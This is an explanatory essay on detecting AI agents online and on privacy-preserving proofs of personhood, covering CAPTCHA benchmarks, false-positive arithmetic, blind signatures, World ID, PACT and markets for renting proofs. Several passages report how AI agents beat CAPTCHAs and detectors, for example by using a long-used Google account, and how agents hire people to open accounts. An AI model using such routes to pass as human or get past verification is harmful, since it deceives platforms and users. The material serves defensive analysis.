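Two reports from September 2026 give opposite impressions of how well AI agents handle CAPTCHAs. *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (郑, 2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's staff showed the company's GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. In the same week, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) described an Anthropic security report in which a CAPTCHA stumped a bot running on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. The bot had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images until the challenge expired, according to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still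 Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). One success and one failure don't establish a success rate, so larger tests are more useful.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in a set order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 90% correct on uncluttered pages. The researchers then repeated eight of the ten kinds and also checked how each model reached its answer, such as whether its clicks and drags looked plausible. On those eight, Opus fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model with the extra checks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. Opus's score for putting scrambled tiles back in order fell from 96.5% to zero.

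By comparison, on the five kinds of puzzle that had a harder version, the added difficulty lowered Opus's score only to 62%. So watching how a visitor solves a puzzle seems to work better than making the puzzle harder. But the researchers wrote their own rules for plausible movement and didn't try to reproduce a full commercial detector. The models also date from early 2026, and newer ones may move a mouse more convincingly.

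In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial defences on live web pages they had built. They began with seven businesses that solve CAPTCHAs for $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand. All seven succeeded in every one of 100 attempts at reCAPTCHA v2, Google's "I'm not a robot" test. At the highest price, an operation with forty accounts that each met one CAPTCHA a day would pay 20 cents a day.

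A rival puzzle, hCaptcha, was harder to beat. Only two of the seven businesses offered to solve it, and one of them succeeded 58% of the time on the hard setting. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its puzzles are still worth using because they slow attackers down and raise their costs. That is partly right, but the second of those businesses solved every hard puzzle for about a fifth of a cent each.

Many sites have replaced puzzles with detectors that run in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, and by default a site accepts scores above 0.5. CAPTCHA-solving businesses had an average success rate of only 23% against it.

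AI agents did much better when the browser had a long-used Google account. Ousat and colleagues tested four agents in browsers with different histories. With such an account, all four got through in at least 18 of 20 attempts, and successful visits scored 0.7 or more. Without that history, the same agents scored 0.1 and never got through. The score depended much more on the account's past than on who was using it, and a person can hand an account to an agent.

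Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five background detectors, each on 150 automated visits. The detectors identified between 33% and 87% of the visits as bots. Roundtable's own product came first, and Turnstile, a detector from the internet company Cloudflare, was one of the two worst. The ranking deserves little weight because Roundtable also chose the tasks. The benchmark included no human visitors, so a detector that called every visitor a bot would have scored 100%.

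All these tests involved short visits to a web page. Reddit and X can watch an account for months, and a program that seems human while it fills in a form may be easier to recognise after a thousand posts.

### How often is a flag right?

A platform needs to know how often its detector wrongly flags people as well as how often it catches bots. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, fewer than the 121.4 million people who use Reddit each day, and its detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people.

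| | If 5% of accounts are bots | If 0.5% of accounts are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Bots flagged | 4,500,000 | 450,000 |
| People | 95,000,000 | 99,500,000 |
| People flagged by mistake | 950,000 | 995,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when bots are rare, the 1% of people it wrongly flags outnumber the bots it catches, even though it catches nearly all of them. In the second column, more than two out of three challenges would go to a person.

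As a platform removes obvious bots, bots make up a smaller share of the remaining accounts, so later flags are more likely to be wrong. Reddit applies its check after removing accounts it considers clearly harmful, so the remaining suspects are harder to classify.

Platforms also don't know which column applies to them. Fortune (2026) explains that detectors can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, so they miss agents that browse like people. The assumed 90% detection rate may also be too high. Roundtable's product caught 87% in Roundtable's own test, and Reddit removed 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, or 62%.

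The assumed 1% false-positive rate may be too high. According to AIMultiple, the bot-detection company DataDome publishes a rate below 0.01%, meaning it challenges fewer than one in 10,000 people. At exactly 0.01%, the detector in the second column would flag only 9,950 people, and 98% of its flags would be right. But this is the seller's own figure, and any company can lower its false-positive rate by flagging fewer visitors and missing more bots.

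Even a very low error rate adds up if the platform tests people often. If it tests each account 100 times a year, with an independent 0.01% chance of a mistake each time, about 1% of people would get at least one wrongful challenge. In practice the mistakes would be connected, because somebody who types unusually fast this week will type fast next week too. Fewer people would then face a wrongful challenge, but some of them would face it repeatedly.

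A wrongful challenge takes most people a few seconds. But if 5% of the wrongly flagged people in the first column couldn't or wouldn't complete it, 47,500 people could lose some use of their accounts. One Reddit user told Huffman's audience that Instagram had mistaken her for a bot and taken away her account. She said she had sent videos of herself but hadn't gotten the account back, and had found no human to appeal to.

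Because Reddit counts user reports as evidence, people who dislike an opinion could deliberately cause mistaken challenges by repeatedly reporting whoever holds it. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post included no specific safeguard against this. Facebook had the same problem in 2014, when one person reported several hundred accounts as fake. Reddit users would only have to touch a sensor, which is much less demanding than producing a legal name, but anyone who could trigger challenges at will could still use them to harass people.

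### Everyone's behaviour, a few people's faces

In the example, only 1% of people have to unlock a device or show a face, but the platform analyses everyone's behaviour. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on what the platform records. Reddit already records when each post arrives, so measuring an account's posting speed requires almost no new information. A platform that records mouse movements and typing rhythm collects much more. Some security systems already use mouse movements to recognise individual users, and the same recordings could help a platform work out which accounts belong to one person.

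As AI agents improve, platforms are pushed to rely more on behavioural evidence, which is more intrusive than technical details. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that behaviour is critical to reliably detecting agents that use ordinary browsers, since they are hard to detect by technical details alone. Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their models failed most often when the test examined how they moved.

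A platform could avoid keeping a permanent record by calculating a score from each recording, deleting the recording within hours and never combining it with data from other sites. It would still monitor everyone, but only users whose accounts looked automated would have to do anything more. By the earlier test, this would not count as mass surveillance, though users would have to trust the company to delete the data.

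Detectors that work across many sites are more worrying. Ousat and colleagues looked at the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major bot-detection services on 10% of them. Two-thirds of those pages used reCAPTCHA v3. The 10% figure is an undercount, because sites often put these services on sign-up or payment pages instead. Since a long-used Google account made such a difference to the score, Google appears able to recognise the same account holder on many unrelated sites, regardless of how it uses that ability.

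Such a detector could also penalise people for protecting their privacy. The agents scored 0.1 in a private browsing window and in a browser with a new account. Ousat and colleagues didn't test people in those conditions, and a person's movements might earn a better score. But someone who deletes her cookies and stays signed out of Google lacks the history that let the agents pass, so she may face more challenges. If the challenge is a selfie video, she could have to show her face more often than people who do less to avoid being recognised.

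## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Someone who deletes her cookies shouldn't have to show her face to prove she isn't a bot. Cryptographers have been working on an alternative since the early 1980s, originally for digital money. An issuer checks a person once and gives her a credential or a batch of tokens. The sites she visits afterwards can confirm that a token is genuine without learning whose it is, and the issuer can't find out where she used it.

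People can prove they are human without saying who they are if the issuer signs their tokens without seeing them. Otherwise, the issuer could recognise the tokens when they came back and know whose they were.

### Signing a hidden message

In a blind signature, the signer signs a message without seeing it and can't recognise it later. David Chaum, who invented the method, wanted banks to issue digital coins without being able to trace how customers spent them. He compared the method to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, the carbon copies the signature onto the slip inside, and the customer throws the envelope away.

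A toy version needs only multiplication and remainders after division by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again, which gives back the original number. Suppose Ana wants a token.

1. She picks a message, 5, which will serve as the token's serial number.
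2. She picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Ana is a person. It raises 7 to the seventh power, which gives 823,543, and returns the remainder, 28.
4. Ana divides 28 by her blinding factor. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. Later she gives a site the numbers 5 and 14. The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, finds that the remainder is 5, and accepts the token.

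The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the site saw 5 and 14. They can't link these pairs by sharing their records, because other messages could have produced the same 7. For example, if Ana had picked the message 10 and the blinding factor 16, she would also have sent the issuer a 7. Every usable message has one blinding factor that produces a 7, so the issuer's records match all tokens equally well, however powerful its computers are.

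Numbers this small offer no protection against forgery. Anyone can work out the secret 7, or pick 14, cube it and claim to hold a signature on 5. Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long and by first scrambling the message with a function that nobody can run backwards.

Privacy Pass, a web standard, uses blind signatures and closely related methods. Mozilla's *PACT* explains that engineers developed it in 2018 because users of Tor, a network that hides visitors' internet addresses, kept running into CAPTCHAs from Cloudflare. A user solved one CAPTCHA, received several tokens, and used one token in place of each later puzzle. Each site keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted, so nobody can use the same one there twice.

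Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 to let owners of its devices skip CAPTCHAs, and the search engine Kagi uses it to avoid linking searches to subscribers' accounts. But Porcelli points out that today's issuers confirm only that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. A scam compound with forty phones could therefore collect as many tokens as forty people.

### Recognising a visitor without knowing her

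A site can't tell whether two tokens both came from Ana or from two strangers. That protects her privacy, but a site that runs a poll needs to detect if she votes twice. It can use a nullifier, which is a code derived from a person's secret credential. The code stays the same each time that person returns to the site, but is different on every other site. Many designs also change the code after a fixed period.

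One way to compute it starts with a secret number, 6, stored on Ana's phone. Each site has a public number for each month, say 5 for a forum this month and 7 for a dating app. Her phone raises the public number to the power of her secret number, divides the result by 23, and keeps the remainder.

| | Forum (public number 5) | Dating app (public number 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (secret 6) | 8 | 4 |
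| Ben (secret 9) | 11 | 15 |

The forum receives an 8 whenever Ana returns this month and an 11 whenever Ben does. If the numbers were realistically large, the forum couldn't link its 8 to the dating app's 4. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes a similar calculation, in which software combines a user's secret with a public value made from the app and the action, such as voting in a particular poll.

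The secret has to be long and random. If a scheme used national identification numbers instead, anyone with a leaked list of them, such as the ones that circulated in South Korea, could compute everybody's nullifiers. Ethereum IPTF describes a defence for schemes that start from such an identifier, in which several parties each hold part of an extra key. Enough of them must take part in the calculation, and they limit how many requests anyone can make.

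The forum also has to know that Ana didn't invent the 8. She can't show her secret, so she uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. If Ana answers correctly every time, her friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

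On the forum, the statement Ana has to prove is roughly "I hold the secret behind one of the credentials this issuer gave out, and I used it to compute this nullifier." Her phone proves it mathematically, without 20 rounds of questions. Porcelli cites a system that can prove on a phone, in under a second, that someone holds a valid digital ID.

### One credential per person

A personhood credential combines these tools. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, which expires or needs renewal so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. Second, the holder appears under a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can connect those pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

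The proposal relies on two things AI can't do: pass as a person offline and forge strong cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs a step in the physical world, but the issuer can rely on one that someone else has already carried out, such as the checks a person went through to get a passport.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one. If a site accepts five, a determined person could open five accounts there, which is too few for a troll farm, and someone turned away by one issuer could try the other four. A single issuer would enforce the limit of one account per person more strictly but would have far more power over its users.

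Personhood credentials are expected to help most against people who pretend to be many people. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator that had asked the public about internet rules. With personhood credentials, the regulator could have accepted one comment per credential without learning anyone's name. A site could also ban an abusive user and recognise the same credential if the user tried to sign up again. A person could also use a credential to vouch for an AI assistant acting for them.

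On a dating app, a limit of one account per credential would stop the worker with forty Elena profiles, unless he could get forty credentials. It wouldn't stop the married man or, as Adler and colleagues concede, someone who hands a verified account to an AI agent. They answer that one catfishing profile does less harm than many. That's true only if the app also limits what one profile can do, since an agent can keep up thousands of conversations from a single account.

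They concede other limits too. About 850 million people have no official identification, so issuers that require it would exclude them. People may censor themselves if they believe somebody can trace their credentials, even when nobody can. Readers may start to dismiss anything posted from an unverified account. Sites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask people for photos of their passports by pretending to renew their credentials.

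The proposal describes what a credential should do but doesn't specify the cryptography. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, define the security goals mathematically and construct protocols that meet them. They compare a real protocol with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job and reveals only what it should. The protocol is secure if an attacker can't achieve more against it than against this party.

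They also add a second type of credential, which people issue to each other to record real relationships. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses both types, in which companies, universities or communities issue the first. Douceur showed why vouching alone can't stop one party from posing as many. This design avoids the problem because a trusted authority establishes that each person is unique, and acquaintances add only evidence of reputation. Acquaintances can still be sincerely wrong, as dozens of women would have been in vouching for Joan Sue Greene.

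No proof about a protocol can guarantee that the issuer checked people properly. Of the three best-developed proposals, one bases that check on an iris scan, one on a government ID and one on an existing account.

### World's iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project of Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its original design, which WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes, works like this:

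1. Ana's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. She visits an Orb, a device that photographs her irises and turns their pattern into an iris code.
3. World's system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, it adds her public key to a public list.
4. When an app asks for proof, her phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds the secret for some key on the list. It also sends a nullifier for that app and action.

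The last step doesn't use the iris code. An app can't learn the code or the public key from the proof, and two apps can't tell from their nullifiers that they share a user.

In April 2026, World replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that people can recover and use on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. World says it has verified about 18 million people, a figure Porcelli cites. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify among the companies that work with World, but reports that it has struggled to win over ordinary users. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks with its credentials.

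Axios describes three levels of World ID verification, and the lower two use a selfie or a government document instead of an iris scan. A selfie is much weaker evidence that a person has no other account, because faces are harder to tell apart than irises when a system has to compare millions of them. A site that displays "verified by World ID" without giving the level would repeat the mistake Twitter made with its blue tick, because users couldn't tell which check an account had passed.

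Critics object most to the iris scan. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* says that people can replace a stolen passport but not an iris, and quotes the whistleblower Edward Snowden: "The human body is not a ticket-punch." Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders, or even a few drinks, could make the system reject real people. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) criticises the company for praising decentralisation while building an app for chat, games and payments with itself at the centre. Regulators in several countries have also intervened.

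World replies that the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy. World also now splits each iris code into shares that different organisations hold, instead of keeping whole codes. For example, a system could split the digit 7 into 3, 9 and 5, whose sum, 17, ends in 7. Even two of these shares together reveal nothing about the 7. The organisations can compare a new code with the old ones by calculating on their shares, without reassembling any code. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reports that World then securely deleted the earlier collection.

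Splitting iris codes among several organisations is a good protection against a hacker stealing one big database. It gives less confidence in World's judgement, because World at first kept readable codes in a database hosted by Amazon, and pleasuretoburn reasonably asks why it didn't split them from the start. Users also have to trust that the Orb deletes what it is supposed to delete and that the organisations don't combine their shares. World also has to keep some record of every iris to stop people from enrolling twice.

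### A government ID that sites never see

A 2024 European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds a government-signed credential with the person's identification data, and each state must make that data unique to one person. Porcelli's Clear Human Web would turn this credential into anonymous tokens.

1. Once per period, say a month, an issuer asks Ana's wallet to prove that it holds a valid ID. It doesn't request her name or any other detail, only a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer.
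2. Her browser sends the issuer a batch of blinded tokens. The issuer signs them and records how many her pseudonym has received.
3. When Ana visits a participating site, the site asks for a token, and her browser supplies one.
4. The site checks the signature against the issuer's public key, confirms that it hasn't seen the token before, and lets her browse for a limited time. It contacts neither the issuer nor the wallet.

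With an intermediary, only the issuer has to register under EU rules that apply from 24 December 2026, and only the issuer sees the signed credential. It would be simpler for each site to ask the wallet directly, but then every site would have to register, and two sites that both received Ana's credential could recognise it and tell they had the same visitor.

A dishonest issuer could still try to mark Ana's tokens by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else. Her browser prevents this by accepting only the key on a public list. It also fetches tokens ahead of time, because otherwise an issuer and a site that compared timestamps might link a new batch to a visit a second later.

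If the state runs the issuer, it can find out who has tokens and how often they collect more, but the blind signatures stop it from learning where people use them. A token reveals which issuer signed it, so if each country has its own issuer, the token also reveals the visitor's country.

The EU already has a similar design for checking age, in which a provider gives people batches of proofs that they are old enough. The Philippine government could use something like it to keep 12-year-olds off social media without sending adults' names to Facebook. But Porcelli notes that the age provider sees each proof it issues, whereas the issuer in his design signs proofs without seeing them.

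### Vouching with an existing account

Techzine reports that Mozilla, Cloudflare, the shopping platform Shopify and the teams behind Chrome and Edge announced a third approach in June 2026, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do damage because they act in bulk. A site therefore needs to know only that a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit, not who the visitor is.

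A limit works only if starting again as someone new is hard. PACT relies on things that most people already have and attackers can't easily get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account.

1. Ana subscribes to a VPN, a service that hides her internet address. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser an Endorsement, a token that vouches for her.
2. She visits a news site that has never seen her. Its "Moderator", which may be the site itself or an outside service, lists the Anchors it trusts. Her browser proves that it has an Endorsement from one of them without revealing which.
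3. The Moderator gives her a Credential with a hidden counter, set to 50, for example.
4. On each visit, the Moderator learns only whether the counter is high enough. It can then raise or lower the counter without seeing the total, or refuse to renew the Credential if she behaves like a spammer.

A PACT token doesn't prove that a human is behind a request, although Techzine writes that it does. According to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft of the underlying design, an AI agent can present its user's Credential, and the Moderator can't tell the agent from the user by the Credential alone. PACT doesn't establish that a person is unique either. If an abuser has *E* Endorsements and can make *X* requests per Credential before a Moderator cuts him off, he can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With six Endorsements and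 500 requests per Credential, he can make 3,000.

Hiding the Anchor also prevents a Moderator from giving a longtime subscriber a larger initial allowance than someone with a throwaway email account, because the difference would reveal which Anchor each had used. Mozilla accepts that everyone's initial allowance will have to suit the weakest Anchor on the list.

PACT's critics worry more about the effects of its success than about its cryptography. They compare it with Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let sites demand proof that a visitor was running approved software. Google abandoned that proposal in 2023 after protests. PACT doesn't require particular software, but critics expect sites to grow steadily more suspicious of visitors without tokens, until tokens become necessary in practice without anyone having decided to require them. Web archives, security researchers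 and people with unusual browsers might then be locked out.

Mozilla replies that any site can become an Anchor and that each site chooses its Moderator. It adds that someone without an Endorsement could fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login, as people do today, and that the operator of an automated service could run its own Anchor. The fallback is the least convincing of these replies. Bots can already beat many CAPTCHAs, so a site that adopts PACT would have good reason to drop them. That would leave a login, which PACT was supposed to make unnecessary.

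The table compares the three schemes. A party listed as learning nothing learns nothing from the scheme itself, but internet addresses and browser details can still reveal who people are.

| | World ID (with an Orb) | Clear Human Web | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer learns | An iris pattern and that it is new, but not where the person uses her ID | That someone has a valid ID, and when she collects tokens, but not where she spends them | What the Anchor already knew about its user, but not where she uses the Endorsement |
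| What the site learns | That the visitor enrolled, and a nullifier for that site and action | That she has a valid token, and which issuer signed it | That she has a Credential in good standing |
| What the state learns | Nothing | Nothing as provider of the ID; who collects tokens if it also runs the issuer | Nothing |
| What exists in December 2026 | A working system with about 18 million enrolled people | A design; the wallets are due this month, and no issuer of this kind exists | Draft specifications from July 2026 |

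PACT's specifications are at an early stage. *MoLE Protocols* (2026) sets out two ways to prove an Endorsement and three kinds of Credential. But the architecture draft has only a placeholder for the section on how Moderators would find out which Anchors vouch for abusers.

### How many visitors can one person be?

Porcelli derives a formula for the number of visitors one person can pretend to be. Let *N*(*p*, *s*, *e*) be the number of separate sessions that person *p* can open on site *s* during period *e*. If the site accepts *n* issuers and issuer *i* gives each pseudonym *k*ᵢ tokens per period, then

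*N*(*p*, *s*, *e*) ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

Each session uses one token that is new to the site, the site accepts tokens only from those issuers, and every token expires at the end of the period. If a site accepts three issuers with limits of 100, 100 and 50 tokens, Ana can therefore appear there as at most 250 visitors per period.

The limits can't be very low, because the same tokens must cover all of Ana's browsing. If she opens 300 sites in a month, her issuer has to give her at least 300 tokens, and she could spend them all on one site. The limits still restrain bulk copying. If the site allows 10 pages a minute and each session lasts 30 minutes, 300 sessions give her at most 90,000 pages a month. A company copying 10 million pages in a month would need the full allowance of 112 people.

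The bound also holds only if every issuer the site accepts is honest and each person uses only one pseudonym with each issuer. A dishonest issuer can sign tokens without checking anyone, which lets in any number of bots until the issuer comes off the public list.

Current EU wallets don't enforce the second condition. The technical rules require wallets to let users hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete them at will. Ana could collect 300 tokens, create a new pseudonym and collect 300 more. With ten pseudonyms, she could appear to be 3,000 different visitors. She may also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

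The issuer could instead count how often it sees the same signed ID. But this works only because the ID is recognisable, which is the privacy flaw the intermediary is meant to contain. It would stop working if wallets adopted a planned fix and presented a different copy of the ID each time. Porcelli prefers a wallet that can prove a person has only one pseudonym for a given purpose. The EU's technical framework lists this as a requirement, but the current pseudonym design doesn't support it.

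### Reading and posting

A poll can't tolerate counting one person as 300, although a newspaper can when it counts visitors. Comment sections have a similar problem with bans, because a troll banned under one anonymous token can return with another, and the site can't recognise him.

A site where people post therefore needs a lasting pseudonym for each person, which a nullifier can provide. Porcelli's ideal version derives the nullifier from the ID, the site and the period, so each person appears exactly once on a site and can still read everything else on the web. This version needs no tokens or issuer, but wallets can't yet produce such a nullifier.

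If the pseudonym changes every month, bans last a month at most and regular commenters keep losing their reputations. Leaving the period out of the calculation makes bans and reputations permanent. This would give the *Huffington Post* the durable names that went with its best discussions, without relying on Facebook's collection of real names. The scheme also has to restore the same pseudonym on a new device when someone loses a phone. Otherwise, banned users could get a new pseudonym by claiming to have lost theirs.

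World's documentation for World ID describes a one-time nullifier, which lets a site detect when someone tries to vote twice, and a separate session identifier, which can stay the same when a user returns.

PACT does less, because a Moderator can lower a user's hidden counter while she is on the site but can't connect one visit with the next. If someone reports her comment two days later, the Moderator can't tell which Credential to penalize. A forum that used PACT would still need ordinary accounts, and PACT would limit how quickly people could create them.

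A lasting pseudonym takes away some privacy even if nobody learns the name behind it. A woman who writes about her illness on one site and her job on another can safely use a different name on each. On a single site that allows one account per person, she would have to choose one subject or let readers see both under the same name.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow each person a few accounts, such as three, with no visible connection between them. One way to do this is to include a slot number from 1 to 3 in the nullifier calculation, which gives each person three unrelated codes. But a troll would also get three accounts, and moderators would have to ban each one separately.

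## What stops people from selling or lending their proof?

A limit of three accounts per person does little to stop a troll who can use other people's proofs, and anonymous proofs are easy to pass on. World, as quoted by Forrester, describes the Orb scan as a one-time process, after which the credential is stored on the user's phone. Anyone who can unlock that phone can then use the credential. An anonymous token can't carry a photograph to check against its holder, as a passport does, because anything like that would reveal who the holder is.

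The same privacy also protects people who sell their tokens. Porcelli accepts that his design can't distinguish a token someone has rented out from one she lets her own software use. A site that catches a spammer also can't find out whose tokens he used.

### Theft, rental, coercion and delegation

Suppose an AI agent joins a forum using Ana's proof. Ana may have had it stolen, rented it out, been threatened into handing it over, or asked the agent to post for her. The forum receives the same valid proof in all four cases.

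Whether someone reports an agent using her credential depends on how the agent got it. If a forum allows one account per person, a theft victim may discover the problem when she tries to join and finds that her credential has already been used, and she can ask the issuer for a new one. Someone who rents hers out won't complain while she is being paid. A woman whose partner controls her phone may want to complain but be too afraid. Someone who sent the agent herself has nothing to complain about.

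Even a complaint doesn't prove theft, because Ana could sell her proof and then report it stolen. A penalty for sellers may also punish victims. Bryan Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) lists loss, theft and coercion alongside fakery as ways people can lose their democratic rights online, so a scheme that stops fakes by punishing robbery victims replaces one harm with another.

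### How Idena's members became tenants

The best evidence on rental comes from Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces what happened using the network's public transaction records. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

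Every one to three weeks, all members had the same two minutes to solve an equal number of picture puzzles. This applied Douceur's simultaneous test to people. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a very quick person could keep up two accounts, or rarely three. During the period they studied, bots didn't succeed in creating accounts.

Idena also discouraged sales by locking up a fifth of everything an account earned. Whoever had the account's secret key could withdraw that money, although doing so destroyed the account. A seller could therefore take the money straight after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing, and the older the account, the more there was to take.

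Operators responded by paying participants to solve the puzzles at the appointed time while controlling the accounts themselves. Some used altered software that hid the keys from the participants. In December 2020 one Russian operator told Idena's team that more than 500 people worked this way. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 a round for at most half an hour's work. Median wages were about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay participants the local median wage and keep most of the reward.

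Twenty-three entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts (roughly 6,000) and nearly half the rewards by May 2022. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

It's less certain how many of these people were exploited. All 31 of the largest pools of accounts showed signs that an operator held the members' keys, and the operators behind about 14% of the network's accounts admitted paying people. But friends who let one member handle the technical work would produce the same transactions as people who didn't know what they had signed up for. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer exploitation partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from its customers. One Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part, and nobody knows whether the children were paid.

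From March 2021, Idena let operators register their pools, which made the pools cheaper to run, and gave each pool one vote however many accounts it had. As a result, in May 2022 people who ran their own accounts had about 89% of the votes with only 27% of the accounts. A forum that accepts unlinkable proofs can't do this, because it can't tell when 500 of its members answer to one operator.

### What accounts and proofs sell for

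World IDs have had a resale market too. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* cites a Chinese outlet's report that sellers were offering iris verifications from Cambodia for less than $30, though the outlet didn't establish that they were genuine. The company behind World ID denied that it had a problem with black-market iris scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud involving World IDs.

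In August 2024 Singapore police arrested four men and a woman on suspicion of trading in World accounts and tokens, and seized more than 200 phones (Singapore Police Force, 2024). A month later the police were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The suspected offence was running a payment business without a licence, and the police warned account holders that they would be liable for any crimes a buyer committed. More recently, EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reported the blockchain investigator ZachXBT's claim that a black market in verified accounts had weakened the project's purpose.

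None of this shows what share of World IDs has been sold or lent. Ohlhaver and colleagues suspect that one-off sales are an early stage. They expect rental to replace sales wherever a proof is worth money, as it did in Idena after the network made sales unattractive.

Some buyers advertise openly. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 public listings collected on 20 February 2026 from RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through the site's channels for software. People may have written some of those 99, and automated browsers may have posted some of the listings that appeared to come from people.

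The researchers sorted 35 listings (12%) into six kinds of abuse, such as opening accounts for a stranger. They then wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings (17.2%). They counted all but one of those as abusive, which gives a higher estimate of the abusive share. Buyers offered $12 to $15 for a new email account, $150 for a verified account on a financial platform, and $60 an hour for someone to pose as a software engineer in job interviews. The median offer across all listings, most of them harmless, was $25.

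These are advertised prices, and requesters had filled fewer than 1% of the places they offered. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listed task, sent a screenshot, and never got paid. Someone who sells a proof to a stranger also risks not being paid.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study of the same market, examined 779 task listings from 31 May. Of these, 30.9% required proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Many of these requirements may be innocent, since a client may want to know who did the job. But identity proof is required often enough in this market that a request for a personhood proof wouldn't look strange.

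Ordinary accounts cost far less. Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, and businesses with banks of SIM cards sell access to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index covers 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

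| Where the phone number comes from | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Such rules seem to raise an attacker's costs, but they do so by identifying everyone who buys a phone number. They also don't help a platform that accepts foreign numbers. On Facebook, for example, an account from a country where prices are low can post about an election in a country where they are high. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's number, so a foreign account stands out, and in the month before national elections prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram.

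Stricter checks at sign-up have created a market for existing accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sellers who offer old accounts and accounts that have already passed an identity check.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

If each person's proof supports *k* accounts per period and rents for *r* dollars, an attacker who wants *N* accounts pays

cost = *N* × *r* / *k*

If a proof rents for $25 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $250,000 a month at one account per proof, or $25,000 at ten. Verifying 10,000 X or Instagram accounts by text message would cost about $1,000. The $25 is an illustrative price that matches the median for all tasks on RentAHuman and is close to the reported price of a World ID, but nobody measured it by renting anonymous proofs.

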